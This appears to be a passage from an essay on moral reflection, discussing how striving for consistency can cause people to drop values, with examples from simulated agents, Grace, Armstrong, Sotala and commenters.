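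Suppose that each round of reflection has a 1% chance of dropping an important value by mistake, and that a dropped value never returns. A person then has about a 90% chance of keeping all their important values after 10 rounds, and about a 37% chance after 100. More reflection could therefore bring them closer to consistency while making it more likely that they have lost an important value. In practice people may recover some dropped values, so these figures are only an illustration.

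Something like this happened to some of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents. An agent that dealt with conflicts only by changing its tolerance could start with a low tolerance and then meet several cases that it intuitively rejected. It would keep lowering its tolerance until its principle covered nothing, not even the typical case at its centre. Its principle and its judgements then agreed perfectly, because it rejected everything.

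Grace is more optimistic about where such changes lead. She imagines a creature that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. She thinks it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a new desire, such as to ride a dolphin. This seems right for prices, because there are numbers between ten and fifteen. But no ranking lies halfway between the teacher's three, so as long as the teacher insists on a ranking, she has to give up one of her opinions. How much a person loses by becoming consistent may therefore depend on whether their conflicts allow a compromise.

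Armstrong suggests precautions such as reducing errors, staying close to the starting point, and identifying in advance the signs of a bad result. In reply, Kaj Sotala questions whether values should have an end point. If people's values are partly adaptations to their surroundings, including their society, those values will keep changing as society does. Sotala suggests thinking less about which final values we would like and more about what kind of process we would like to go through.

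Another commenter proposed that reflection should never be allowed to make a morality simpler, so that people couldn't become consistent just by dropping values. Someone objected with the example of a person who believes in different moral rules for different races. The proposal would forbid this person from adopting a single set of rules for everyone, because that would make their morality simpler, even though it would also make it more consistent.
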